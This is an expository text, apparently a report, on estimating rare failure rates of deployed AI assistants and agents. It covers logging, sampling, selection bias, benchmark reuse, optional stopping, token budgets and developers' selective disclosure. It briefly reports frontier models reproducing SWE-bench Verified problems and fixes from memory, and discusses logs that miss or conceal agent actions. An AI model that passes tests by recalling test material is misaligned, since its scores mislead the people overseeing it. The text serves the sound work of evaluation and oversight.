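Because no customer sees the candidate's reply, shadow running can't show whether someone would have noticed a false answer or acted on it. Agents are also harder to shadow than chatbots. If the candidate chooses to delete a folder, the developer can record the command but can't carry it out. Suppose a coding session has 50 tool calls, and at each one there is a 5% chance that the candidate would choose a different command from the current model. The two would choose the same commands throughout in only about 8% of sessions (0.95⁵⁰). After their choices first differ, the results of the current model's commands no longer fit what the candidate did. The developer can still record the candidate's next action at each point, but measuring the candidate's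 rate of harmful sessions would require running it on a disposable copy of the customer's files.

In a small first release, a fraction of customers use the candidate in place of the current system. Suppose a chat assistant has 10 million sessions a day and the developer gives the candidate a random 1% of them. If one session in 10,000 fails, those 100,000 sessions will contain about 10 failures a day. The daily count could vary by chance from about 4 to 17, but a week would bring about 70 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within about 25%. A failure that occurs once in a million sessions would appear about once in ten days, so a week-long trial would miss it about half the time.

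The customers who still have the current model provide a comparison from the same days, which matters because failure rates in OpenAI's data typically varied more from week to week than from model to model. Suppose the current model also fails once in 10,000 sessions, and the developer will pause the release if the candidate has more than 15 failures on its first day. If the candidate is no worse than the current model, there is a 5% chance of a needless pause. If it fails twice as often, there is an 84% chance of a pause, after about 20 failures instead of the 2,000 that a full release would have produced that day. These figures apply only if failures are discovered immediately, and a customer may not notice a deleted backup for months.

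Ten failures a day may be acceptable if each one is a badly formatted table or a search that the customer has to repeat, because the harm is small, the customer can notice it, and the developer can fix it. Ten a day would not be acceptable if one could kill somebody or publish their medical records, since withdrawing the model would not undo the harm. A small release also gives little protection against deliberate misuse. If the developer randomly assigns the candidate model to 1% of accounts, someone who opens 100 accounts has a 63% chance of getting it on at least one.

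Whether the coding assistant's failures can be undone depends on the kind of failure. The developer can restore a deleted file if it keeps a snapshot of each project, but someone else may have a published password within minutes. The developer could start with snapshots switched on and publishing switched off. A low failure rate would then apply only to use under those settings.

If the developer would otherwise have released the system to everyone, the trial prevents harm. If it would have held the system back, the trial's failures are extra harm, which the developer has to subtract from the value of the data.

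### Data collected for another purpose

A company with a lot of live data may be tempted to look for a safety claim the data could support. Using evidence from self-driving cars, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that people often treat records kept for regulators as if they were designed to compare systems.

California required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report their mileage and their disengagements, which are occasions when a human driver takes over or the system gives up control. Disengagements per mile can't reliably rank companies by safety, because companies choose their own routes, vehicles and testing strategies. Suppose two companies have equally good cars, which average one disengagement per 10,000 miles on motorways and ten in cities. A company that does 90% of its driving on motorways will report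 1.9 disengagements per 10,000 miles, and one that does 90% in cities will report 9.1. A company could also lower its figure by telling drivers to take over less readily, which might make its tests more dangerous.

The reports did not cover private roads, simulations and some testing outside California. The state has since changed its reporting rules, so figures from different years may not measure the same thing. California's Department of Motor Vehicles describes the reports as records of individual companies' activity rather than comparisons between them.

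The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, requires certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. These reports help the agency spot dangerous faults, but they don't include the number of miles driven. Some are incomplete or unverified, and several may describe the same crash. A company whose cars transmit data after every impact will also learn of more crashes than one that waits for customers to report them, so better monitoring can make a company look less safe.

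Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had the missing mileage. Its 2024 study compared crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles with benchmarks for human drivers. Lin and colleagues consider this kind of study stronger evidence than the two sets of official reports, provided that the human benchmark matches the cars' locations, road types and driving conditions. But at the American death rate given earlier, human drivers would cause about 0.08 deaths on average over that distance, so a record of no deaths would be almost no evidence about the risk of fatal crashes. Waymo also had an interest in the result, but outsiders couldn't have made the same comparison from public crash reports. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend open methods and independent replication where possible, rather than barring companies from evaluating their own systems.

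To prevent such mistakes, they propose an "evaluation contract", which states what has to be true for the data to support a particular claim. It covers the outcome, the exposure (the opportunities for that outcome to occur), the conditions of use, the way the data were captured, and who controls the data and the comparison. For a claim that the coding assistant stays within its limit of 5 harmful sessions in 10,000, a contract might specify that:

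- the outcome is a harmful action, not an alert or a complaint;
- the denominator is every customer session, including abandoned ones;
- the claim holds only if at most 20% of sessions are long and unattended;
- the developer will publish the grader's error rates and the number of sessions with incomplete logs;
- the comparison is with the previous model over the same weeks, and an outside evaluator can repeat the count.

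Lin and colleagues have only proposed the contract and haven't tried it on a real system. It contains no rule for how large a mismatch is acceptable, so the developer has to calculate that for each claim. The 20% in the example comes from the earlier estimate of how many unattended sessions would push the assistant over its limit.

### From the claim to the log

Once the developer has written down the claim, it can work out which fields the log needs.

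| What to record | What the developer can find out from it |
|---|---|
| Outcome of the session | Whether an alert or complaint involved real harm |
| Exposure: every session and its length | Whether failures rose because the assistant got worse or because people used it more |
| Conditions of use: task, permissions, supervised or not | Whether the rate will hold when the mix of use changes |
| Versions of the model, its instructions and its tools | Which change came before a rise in failures |
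| Tool calls and their results | Whether the assistant deleted a file or only tried to |
| Human interventions: rejected commands, corrections, takeovers | How often a person prevented harm |
| Coverage: whether the log is complete and the grader ran | Whether the lack of a flag means that nothing happened |

A failure count can mislead without a suitable denominator. Suppose customers report 30 wrongly deleted files in March and 60 in April, while sessions increase from 100,000 to 300,000. The rate falls from 3 to 2 per 10,000 sessions. But if the average session shortens from an hour to half an hour, the rate per 10,000 hours rises from 3 to 4. The coding assistant's limit applies to sessions, but a developer that also records their length can calculate both rates.

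The version field has to cover more than the model. None of the three changes that made Claude Code worse would have shown up in a log that recorded only the model's name.

Human interventions can explain a difference that otherwise looks like a property of the model. The coding assistant did harm in 2.5 of every 10,000 supervised sessions and 15 of every 10,000 unattended ones. Suppose the log records that customers rejected a harmful command in another 10 of every 10,000 supervised sessions. Without those rejections, the supervised rate might have been 12.5 per 10,000. That would mean the assistant behaved almost as badly in supervised sessions as in unattended ones, and customers prevented most of the harm. If customers start approving commands without reading them, the supervised rate could rise fivefold with no change to the model.

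### When nothing was recorded

An empty field can mean either that nothing went wrong or that the logging failed. For example, Anthropic ran some contractor chats without its bioweapon filters. The tagging was off too, so the lack of tags was not evidence of safety.

Even a small share of missing logs can matter when failures are rare. Suppose a trial has 100,000 sessions, of which 98,000 have complete logs containing 10 failures. If none of the 2,000 missing sessions failed, the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, but if all of them did, it is 201 in 10,000. Without assumptions about the missing sessions, the developer could show that the trial stayed within the limit of 5 in 10,000 only if it had lost at most 40 logs. Assuming that lost sessions fail as often as others would give a rate of about 1 in 10,000, but lost sessions may fail more often because crashes may both cause failures and destroy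 logs.

He and Yu (2026), in *Agent-Native Telemetry*, describe a way to detect such gaps. They designed it for server records that AI agents read when diagnosing faults, but the same checks should be useful for agents' own logs:

1. The software that produces the records numbers them in sequence and keeps a count of any it had to drop.
2. It groups them into signed batches, each containing a code calculated from the previous batch, so that a changed or missing batch breaks the chain.
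3. The system that collects the records regularly stores the latest number somewhere else, so that nobody can secretly delete the end of the log.
4. When someone requests the records for a period, a program checks the chain and marks that period as complete, truncated, tampered or gap.

In the authors' tests, the checks caught all 500 attempts to alter stored records, but they can't detect an event that the logging software wasn't set up to observe. A developer that isn't worried about tampering could use a simpler method, which writes one record when each session opens and another when it closes, and records the grader's result even when it finds no failure.

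### What current systems capture

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies of agents' logs published between 2024 and August 2026. Logging systems commonly record model calls and tool calls, with their inputs, results and timing. They less often record how agents' actions are connected. If one agent asks another to tidy a project and the second deletes a folder, the log may show both events but not that the request led to the deletion.

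The review also found that fewer systems record an agent's reasoning or the permissions under which it acted. If a log omits the reasoning, software can only infer a plausible version later from the agent's inputs and outputs. Without a record of permissions, a developer may be unable to tell whether an agent misused access it was supposed to have or obtained access it wasn't supposed to have.

Most of these systems run inside the agent's own software, where they can link each action to a task but may miss effects elsewhere. A smaller number observe the agent from outside. AgentSight, for example, monitors encrypted traffic and the operating system, so it could record a file deletion that the agent's own log missed, but someone would have to work out which task the deletion belonged to. Only a few combine both approaches. Wang and colleagues compare logging systems on ten criteria, none of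 which covers human interventions or missing records. A developer that adopts an existing system should therefore check whether it covers both.

Practitioners describe similar problems. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST also known as AI 800-4, drew on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025. More than 10 federal agencies and about 200 outside experts took part in the workshops. They reported that:

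- logs are scattered across servers and components, which makes it difficult to reconstruct what a system did;
- companies make too little use of telemetry to understand how people use their systems;
- companies often don't know who the users are, although the stakes differ if they are children or doctors;
- there are no accepted standards for what to measure or how;
- correct labels for live data are often late, expensive or unavailable, so a company may have nothing to check its grader against;
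- people tend to ignore automatic requests for feedback unless they are unhappy.

The report collects what people said and wrote, but doesn't measure how common or serious each problem is. Several of the gaps are easier to close before a small release than afterwards. For example, a developer can give every session an identifier that all its components share, but old logs that lack one may be impossible to match up.

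### Which logs to keep and label

Storing logs often costs less than having people review them. Cloud services typically charge $0.10 to $0.50 per gigabyte to take in logs, according to He and Yu. At those rates, logging 10 million sessions a day at one megabyte each would cost $1,000 to $5,000 a day, plus charges for searching the logs later. At five minutes per log, one person would need more than 400 working years to read a single day's sessions.

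A developer can keep the small fields, such as length, versions, outcome and coverage, for every session. It needs the full log for flagged sessions and for a random sample of the others. A design by He and Yu sends detailed diagnostic text to long-term storage only when something triggers a rule, which helps engineers investigate known kinds of fault. But a developer that deletes every unflagged log can't find out how many failures its grader missed. Developers should also record each log's probability of selection, because they need it to calculate inverse-probability weights.

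To choose which of the stored logs people should label, the developer can use stratified importance sampling. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, developed a version that doesn't require the developer to know beforehand how much results vary within each group. It divides the cases into groups, gives each group a number of labels proportional to its size, and favours likely failures within the group. The estimated failure rate is

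Σⱼ wⱼ × (1/nⱼ) Σᵢ zᵢpᵢ/qᵢ,

where wⱼ is group j's share of all cases and nⱼ is its number of labels. For each labelled case i in the group, zᵢ is 1 if it is a failure and 0 if not, pᵢ is its chance of selection under random sampling within the group, and qᵢ is the chance actually used.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often the coding assistant edits a file that the customer hadn't mentioned. It can label 1,000 logs, so it takes 700 from short sessions and 300 from long ones, matching their shares of use. A model marks 10% of the long sessions as suspicious, and the developer draws half of the 300 from these. Each suspicious log counts as 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and each of the others as 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. If reviewers find 15 failures among the suspicious logs and 1 among the rest, the estimated rate for long sessions is

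(15 × 0.2 + 1 × 1.8)/300 = 1.6%.

If the same method gives 0.2% for short sessions, the overall estimate is 0.7 × 0.2% + 0.3 × 1.6% = 0.62%.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested the method on six datasets where they already knew which answers were wrong. The table shows the number of labels random sampling would need divided by the number the method needs for the same precision, so a figure below 1 means random sampling needed fewer labels.

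| Data and error rate | Labels | Groups only | Favouring likely errors only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private company data, 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Private company data, 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis, 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default, 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

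On the company data, 500 well-chosen labels were worth about 3,200 random ones. Combining the two techniques also helped with the breast cancer data, where favouring likely errors alone had made the estimate slightly worse. But with 80 labels on another set of handwritten digits, favouring likely errors saved more labels alone (a factor of 3.44) than when combined with groups (a factor of 2.20). A method that updates its choices after seeing some labels did better still on MNIST, but the developer has to label in several rounds.

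These tests used classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers and give each a confidence score. An agent's log contains no such score, so the developer would need another model to estimate how suspicious the log looks, and the saving would depend on that model's accuracy. The researchers tried several settings for how strongly to favour likely errors, and the table shows representative ones, but a developer has to choose a setting before it has the labels. It could begin with a weak preference, which limits the damage if the suspicion scores are poor.

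### Privacy and consent

A complete log of an agent's work may contain a customer's source code, passwords and medical questions. Rao and colleagues list the risk of invading users' privacy among the barriers to monitoring. Removing names may not be enough, because the times and details of an agent's activities can still identify its user. Companies may also lack the legal right to share logs containing personal data without consent, and may have promised business customers not to share them.

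One compromise is to record basic facts about every session but record its content only with permission. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a service for running scientific computations with AI agents. The service records each user's usage but captures content only with consent.

The developer can use the basic records to partly correct for differences between customers who consent to share content and those who don't. Suppose 10% of consenting customers' sessions are unattended, compared with 30% of all customers' sessions. The content logs alone would then put the coding assistant under its limit, but reweighting them to match all customers, as with the earlier test sessions, would put it over. The developer can correct only for differences that the basic records contain, so it needs to have recorded whether each session was unattended, including for customers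 who refused to share content.

Another option is to have an automatic grader read every session and store only its verdict. This gives wide coverage while keeping little personal data, though some customers may object to a machine reading their work. The developer also can't regrade old sessions after discovering a new kind of failure or a fault in the grader. Anthropic found its overlooked January incident only because it still had the transcripts. A developer could keep full logs for as long as it usually takes to discover that a grader has missed something, and keep only verdicts after that.

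### Legal duties to keep logs

The European Union's AI Act will require logs for systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. A general coding assistant would not normally be classed as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it after release.

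These duties have not started because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The amended law, published on EUR-Lex, generally exempts systems already in use before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

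Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Other laws, particularly data protection laws, can change that period. Providers also need a plan for monitoring their systems after release. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* reports that the Commission must publish guidance and a template for these plans by 2 September 2027.

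Article 12 of the EU AI Act mostly describes what the logs are for and leaves the choice of fields to the provider. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual fields, such as inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, aren't enough when people and AI work together. Those fields can leave out who delegated a task, whether anyone exercised oversight, and how people dealt with misunderstandings. This is the paper's interpretation of the law, not a ruling by a court or regulator.

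The law requires systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, to log at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. An evaluator could use these logs to check how often a match was wrong. But the law doesn't require logging input data from searches without a match, so a log with only the required fields would not show how often the system had failed to recognise someone in the database.

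## Errors that come from which cases enter the data

A face-recognition log that contains only successful matches gives the wrong failure rate, however many searches it covers. This error is called selection bias, and it occurs when the observed cases differ systematically from those the forecast is about. It can mislead a developer who hides nothing and makes no arithmetic mistakes.

### How large the error is

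Suppose a developer can study only 60% of a chat assistant's traffic. The other 40% is excluded, perhaps because it comes from business accounts or includes attachments, which OpenAI left out of its simulation. The assistant fails 2 times per 10,000 conversations in the traffic the developer can study and 8 times per 10,000 in the excluded traffic. The true rate is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 per 10,000, but the developer will measure 2 per 10,000.

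Let R be 1 for a conversation that the developer can observe and 0 for any other, and let Y be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The average over the observed conversations is E[RY]/E[R]. Subtracting the true average, E[Y], gives the bias:

bias = (E[RY] − E[R]E[Y]) / E[R] = cov(R, Y) / E[R].

E[R] is the share of conversations observed, and the covariance is negative if those conversations fail less often than the rest. In the example, the covariance is 0.6 × 2 − 0.6 × 4.4 = −1.44 per 10,000. Dividing by 0.6 gives −2.4 per 10,000, which is the failure rate among observed conversations (2) minus the rate among all conversations (4.4).

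The formula doesn't contain the number of conversations graded, so grading more of the open traffic can't reduce the bias. With 10,000 open conversations, the developer would expect 2 failures, and a 95% interval would run from 0.2 to 7.2 per 10,000, which includes the true rate. With 100,000 conversations and 20 failures, the interval would be 1.2 to 3.1, which excludes the true rate. With 10 million, it would be 1.9 to 2.1, and the developer would be very confident in an estimate less than half the true rate.

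Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, writes the same error in terms of a correlation:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ,

where ρ is the correlation between being observed and the outcome, f is the share of the population observed, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. A random sample with the same typical error would contain about

f / ((1 − f)ρ²)

cases. If the data cover half of a population and the correlation is 0.05, this comes to 400. Half of the Americans eligible to vote in 2016 was about 115 million people, so their answers would have been about as accurate as those of 400 people chosen at random.

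Using a large survey from that election, Meng estimated that Trump's voters were slightly less likely than others to report their preference, with a correlation of about −0.005. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would miss Trump's support by about 2.5 percentage points, while the usual formula would give a margin of error of 0.06 points.

When failures are rare, even a very small correlation between failure and inclusion in the data makes an estimate much less accurate. The correlation in the chat example is only −0.014, and it would be only −0.026 if every failure were in the excluded traffic. Yet grading all of the open traffic would be no more accurate than grading about 7,600 conversations drawn at random from all traffic.

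A small random sample of the missing cases can therefore improve the estimate more than millions of extra cases from the open traffic. If the developer could grade 20,000 random conversations from the excluded 40%, it would expect to find 16 failures, or 8 per 10,000. Combining that rate with the open-traffic rate of 2 per 10,000, weighted by share of traffic, would give an overall estimate of about 4.4 per 10,000, with a standard error of 0.8.

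### Prompts that an earlier model failed

Developers often build tests from requests that have caused trouble before. OpenAI used this method to build the hard prompts that Williams and colleagues compared with deployment simulation. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed violent content in response to 16.9% of these prompts, more than a thousand times the rate in real replies (13.7 per 100,000).

Testing a new model only on prompts where the current model failed makes the new model look too good in comparison. Suppose the current model failed in 500 of 1 million logged conversations. The developer replays those 500 through the new model, which fails in 100 of them, so failures seem to have fallen by 80%. Part of that drop is luck, because even the current model wouldn't fail in all 500 a second time. The new model may also fail in some of the other 999,500 conversations, which the test leaves out.

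To correct this, the developer also needs to sample the other conversations, with known probabilities. Suppose it replays 20,000 of them, chosen at random, and finds 6 failures. Each conversation in this sample represents about 50, so the estimate for the candidate is 100 + 6 × 50 = 400 failures per million, compared with 500 for the current model. The estimated improvement is 20% instead of 80%, and since the candidate's estimate has a standard error of about 120 failures per million, there may be no improvement.

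OpenAI's results for non-violent wrongdoing show a similar gap. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, failures on the hard prompts fell from 7.7% to zero, but the rate in real use fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000.

A test built from one model's failures can also change how other models rank. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used each of 18 language models to remove the easy questions from four datasets. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, where random guessing would score about 33%. The models' ranking depended on which one was used for filtering, and a model did much worse on questions filtered with the same underlying model. Human annotators were also more likely to have disagreed on the questions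 that remained.

Mistakes in the test accumulate in the same way, because a model "fails" every question that has a wrong answer key. This makes models look worse than they are. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the company's o3 model hadn't consistently solved them in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, such as tests that accepted only a function with a particular name that the problem never mentioned. If a developer had built a new test from o3's failures, more than half of its problems would have been faulty.

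In physics, an even higher proportion of the apparent failures were not the model's mistakes. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists checked questions from six benchmarks. On three that drew on public sources, they reviewed 152 cases in which graders had marked every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol wrong. Only four were mistakes by the model. The rest came from faulty questions, wrong reference answers, or graders that rejected correct answers written in a different form.

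Checking only failed answers can create a bias in the opposite direction. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and the grader wrongly rejects 10 correct answers and wrongly accepts 10 incorrect ones. The score is 70, which happens to be right. If experts review only the rejected answers, they will raise it to 80. Ansari and colleagues reviewed only failed questions on four of the six benchmarks, so some of their corrected scores may be too high. This can't explain the whole increase, because GPT-5.6 Sol's score also rose from 61.0% to 87.2% on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems about the physics of materials, where they didn't apply this limit. A developer with less time could review a random sample of accepted answers alongside the rejected ones.

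### Tuning a system against one test

A developer usually tests a system many times while improving it, and each reuse of the same test makes the result less trustworthy. Suppose the coding assistant's true rate of harmful sessions is 6 per 10,000, which is over its limit of 5. The developer writes ten versions of its instructions, none of which changes this rate, and runs each version through 40,000 simulated sessions. Any one version has a 24% chance of appearing to meet the limit. If the results vary independently, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the ten will appear to meet it, and the lowest measured rate will average about 4.2 per 10,000.

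If all ten versions face the same requests, their results will be more alike, so picking the best one will exaggerate its performance less. But if the developer reads the failures, adds an instruction to prevent each one, and then tests on the same requests again, the instructions may fix only those cases. For example, the assistant might leave one customer's backup folder alone but still delete other customers' backups. The measured failure rate could then fall to zero while the rate in real use barely changes.

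A model can also learn a public test during training. OpenAI found that every advanced model it checked could reproduce parts of SWE-bench Verified from memory, either details of the problem descriptions or the original programmers' fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one case its reasoning included details from the release notes of a later version of the software.

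Reuse and exposure both make a system look better than it is. On SWE-bench Verified, faulty problems lowered scores while exposure raised them, so the overall score could be plausible even if both errors were large. OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation after finding faults in roughly 30% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

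The remedy is to set aside some cases that the developer doesn't see until it has finished making changes. In the example with ten versions, the developer would choose the best version and run it through 40,000 new sessions. It should expect about 24 failures, or 6 per 10,000, because the luck that made this version look best won't carry over. If the developer then changes the instructions in response to the new failures, it needs another set of unseen cases for the next check.

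Developers with a product already in use get new cases every day from customer conversations. Tests of rare situations are harder to replace because somebody has to write them. OpenAI updated its GPT-6 Astra report in September 2026 to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training the model. Building a test after training keeps its cases out of the training data, but the company can still adjust the system after seeing the results.

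### Stopping when the result looks good

Suppose a developer compares the candidate with the current model and treats a difference as real if the p-value is below 0.05. If there is no real difference, one test at the end has a 5% chance of a false alarm. But if the developer tests after each fifth of the data and stops at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 14%. The increase is less than fivefold because each test includes the data from earlier ones. Half of these false alarms favour the candidate. With unlimited tests, a false alarm eventually becomes almost certain.

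A developer can do this without noticing. Suppose it runs the coding assistant through batches of 2,000 sessions, tries a fix after any batch with a harmful session, and stops at the first clean batch. If none of the fixes works and the true rate of harmful sessions stays at 5 per 10,000, each batch has a 37% chance of being clean. The developer then has a 90% chance of seeing a clean batch within five tries and concluding that it solved the problem.

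Stopping data collection when the results look good makes a system look safer than it is, and stopping as soon as a failure appears has the opposite effect. One solution is to decide the number of checks in advance and require stronger evidence at each. With five equally spaced checks, requiring a p-value below about 0.016 keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

If the developer doesn't know how often it will check, it can use a sequential test that is valid at any stopping time. For the coding assistant, such a test could compare a rate at the limit, 5 per 10,000, with a hoped-for rate of 2 per 10,000. After n sessions with k harmful ones, the evidence for the lower rate is

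L ≈ 0.4ᵏ × e^(0.0003n).

L starts at 1, grows slightly with each harmless session and falls by 60% with each harmful one. If the true rate is at or above the limit, the expected value of L never exceeds 1. In that case, a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 guarantees that L has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the developer checks it. So the developer can stop and accept the assistant as soon as L reaches 20.

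That takes about 10,000 sessions if none are harmful, and each harmful session adds about 3,000. A test with a size fixed in advance would need only 6,000 harmless sessions, so being able to stop at any time requires more testing. If the true rate were 2 per 10,000, the sequential test would take about 26,000 sessions on average. The developer shouldn't use the raw failure rate at the stopping point as its forecast, because the test tends to stop after a stretch with unusually few failures.

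The AI Security Institute's optstop mostly avoids this problem by stopping when an estimate is precise or stable. For rare failures, though, how precise the estimate looks also depends on the results.

### Limits on effort

An AI agent may need hours and millions of tokens to finish a difficult task. If the evaluator stops it at a lower limit and records a failure, the score counts only the successes that fit within that limit. Long tasks are the most likely to exceed it, so the score understates what the agent can do. When the ability is dangerous, such as hacking, the score also understates the risk.

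McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute measured the effect in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks, and added earlier data on hacking tasks. The models attempted each task ten times. They could summarise their earlier work when it became too long and submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, the models received feedback on whether each answer was correct. The table shows the average improvement over results at the usual budget, or at the top of the usual range where budgets vary.

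| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
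| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. On that benchmark, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving early, while later models generally kept improving as the budget grew. A fixed budget therefore understates the ability of newer models more than that of older ones, and a developer that tests both with the same small budget may miss much of the improvement.

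The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of hacking task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the most capable models tested, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to 14 hours. The upward trend over the previous year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget. In one simulated attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

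Evaluators can correct for this by raising the token budget and plotting the score against it. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, that score is only a lower limit on what the model can do. McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat when the score grows by less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that measure, all six models were still improving at the largest budget on TerminalBench, as were all ten models on a set of 71 hacking tasks. Even a flat curve may understate what the model can do, because different tools might let it make better use of the tokens.

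A generous test can overstate what a model does in ordinary use. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when models were told whether each answer was right, but 8.3 when they weren't. An attacker can often tell whether a break-in worked and try again, whereas a customer with a medical question usually has no way to pick the right answer out of several. A test should give the model the same budget and feedback it would have in the use the developer wants to forecast.

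Short tests can also miss harm unrelated to ability. Suppose the coding assistant takes a harmful action 3 times in every 10,000 hours of work, and its unattended sessions last five hours. About 15 in 10,000 of these sessions will include a harmful action. If the test stops every session after an hour, the developer will measure harmful actions in about 3 in 10,000 of sessions and conclude that the assistant is under its limit.

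### When reweighting cannot help

Inverse-probability weights can't correct for the excluded 40% of the chat assistant's traffic, because those conversations had no chance of selection. The developer can still work out how high the failure rate in those conversations would have to be to change its decision. Suppose the limit is 5 failures per 10,000 conversations. The open traffic makes up 60% of the total and has 2 failures per 10,000, so it contributes 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The assistant therefore exceeds its limit only if it fails more than (5 − 1.2)/0.4 = 9.5 times per 10,000 excluded conversations. The developer then has to judge whether business customers could plausibly see failures almost five times as often as everyone else. That may be unlikely if they use the assistant for similar questions, but it may be plausible if they have connected it to their databases.

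Weights also fail when nobody knows the rule that decided which cases entered the data. Suppose customers with the most sensitive work are more likely to refuse to share their conversations and also see more failures. If the developer has no record of how sensitive the work is, its estimate of the failure rate will be too low even after reweighting. The developer could not detect this from the shared conversations alone. As Meng points out, everyone in a sample was observed, so the sample contains no direct information about the correlation between being observed and the outcome.

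Past outcomes can supply that information. After an election, a pollster can use the true result to calculate the correlation for each state, and Meng suggests using the range of values as a starting point for the next election. A developer could do the same with earlier releases if it could estimate the failure rate across all traffic, for example with an automatic grader that reads every conversation and stores only its verdict. Suppose the overall rate was 1.8, 2.2 and 2.6 times the rate in shared conversations for the last three releases. A rate of 2 per 10,000 in shared conversations would then suggest an overall rate between 3.6 and 5.2 per 10,000. If the developer's limit were 5 per 10,000, it would have reason to hold the release until it could examine some of the missing conversations.

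## When the developer chooses which evidence exists

The selection errors described so far can arise by accident. But a developer usually wants to release its system, and it decides which tests to run, which results to publish and which outsiders get access. An approver, such as a regulator, a business customer or a member of the company's own board, may then have to rely on that evidence. Economists have long studied the same problem in markets where sellers know more about their goods than buyers do.

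### What to infer from silence

Suppose a developer has measured its coding assistant's rate of harmful sessions. The approver knows the developer has a result, and thinks the measured rate is equally likely to be 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 per 10,000 sessions. The developer can publish the result or say nothing, but can't lie.

If no developer published its rate, the approver would assume the average, 6. A developer with a rate of 2 or 4 would therefore do better by publishing. The silent developers would then have rates of 6, 8 or 10, which average 8, so one with a rate of 6 would publish too. That leaves 8 and 10, which average 9, so one with a rate of 8 would also publish. Only a developer with the worst rate, 10, gains nothing by publishing, so the approver should assume that a silent developer has a rate of 10.

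Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both published in 1981, each present a version of this argument. If it held for AI companies, nobody would need to force them to publish their results.

Ronald Dye explained one reason why it can fail in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Outsiders may not know whether the developer has a result at all. Suppose half of all developers never ran the test, and the approver can't tell which. Developers with a rate of 8 or 10 can now hide among them, and the average rate behind a silence is

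(0.5 × 6 + 0.1 × 8 + 0.1 × 10) / 0.7 ≈ 6.9.

A developer with a rate of 10 therefore looks much better by not publishing it. If only 10% of developers had skipped the test, a rate of 8 would be worth publishing, and the approver would infer a rate of 8.6 for a developer that published nothing. So the approver benefits from knowing that a developer ran a test, even without seeing the result.

### Designing a test that the system will pass

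A developer that publishes every result honestly can still choose a test that favours it. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed this kind of choice in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). In their example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate defendants, 30% of whom are guilty. Even though the judge knows exactly how the investigation works and interprets the results correctly, the prosecutor can get 60% of defendants convicted.

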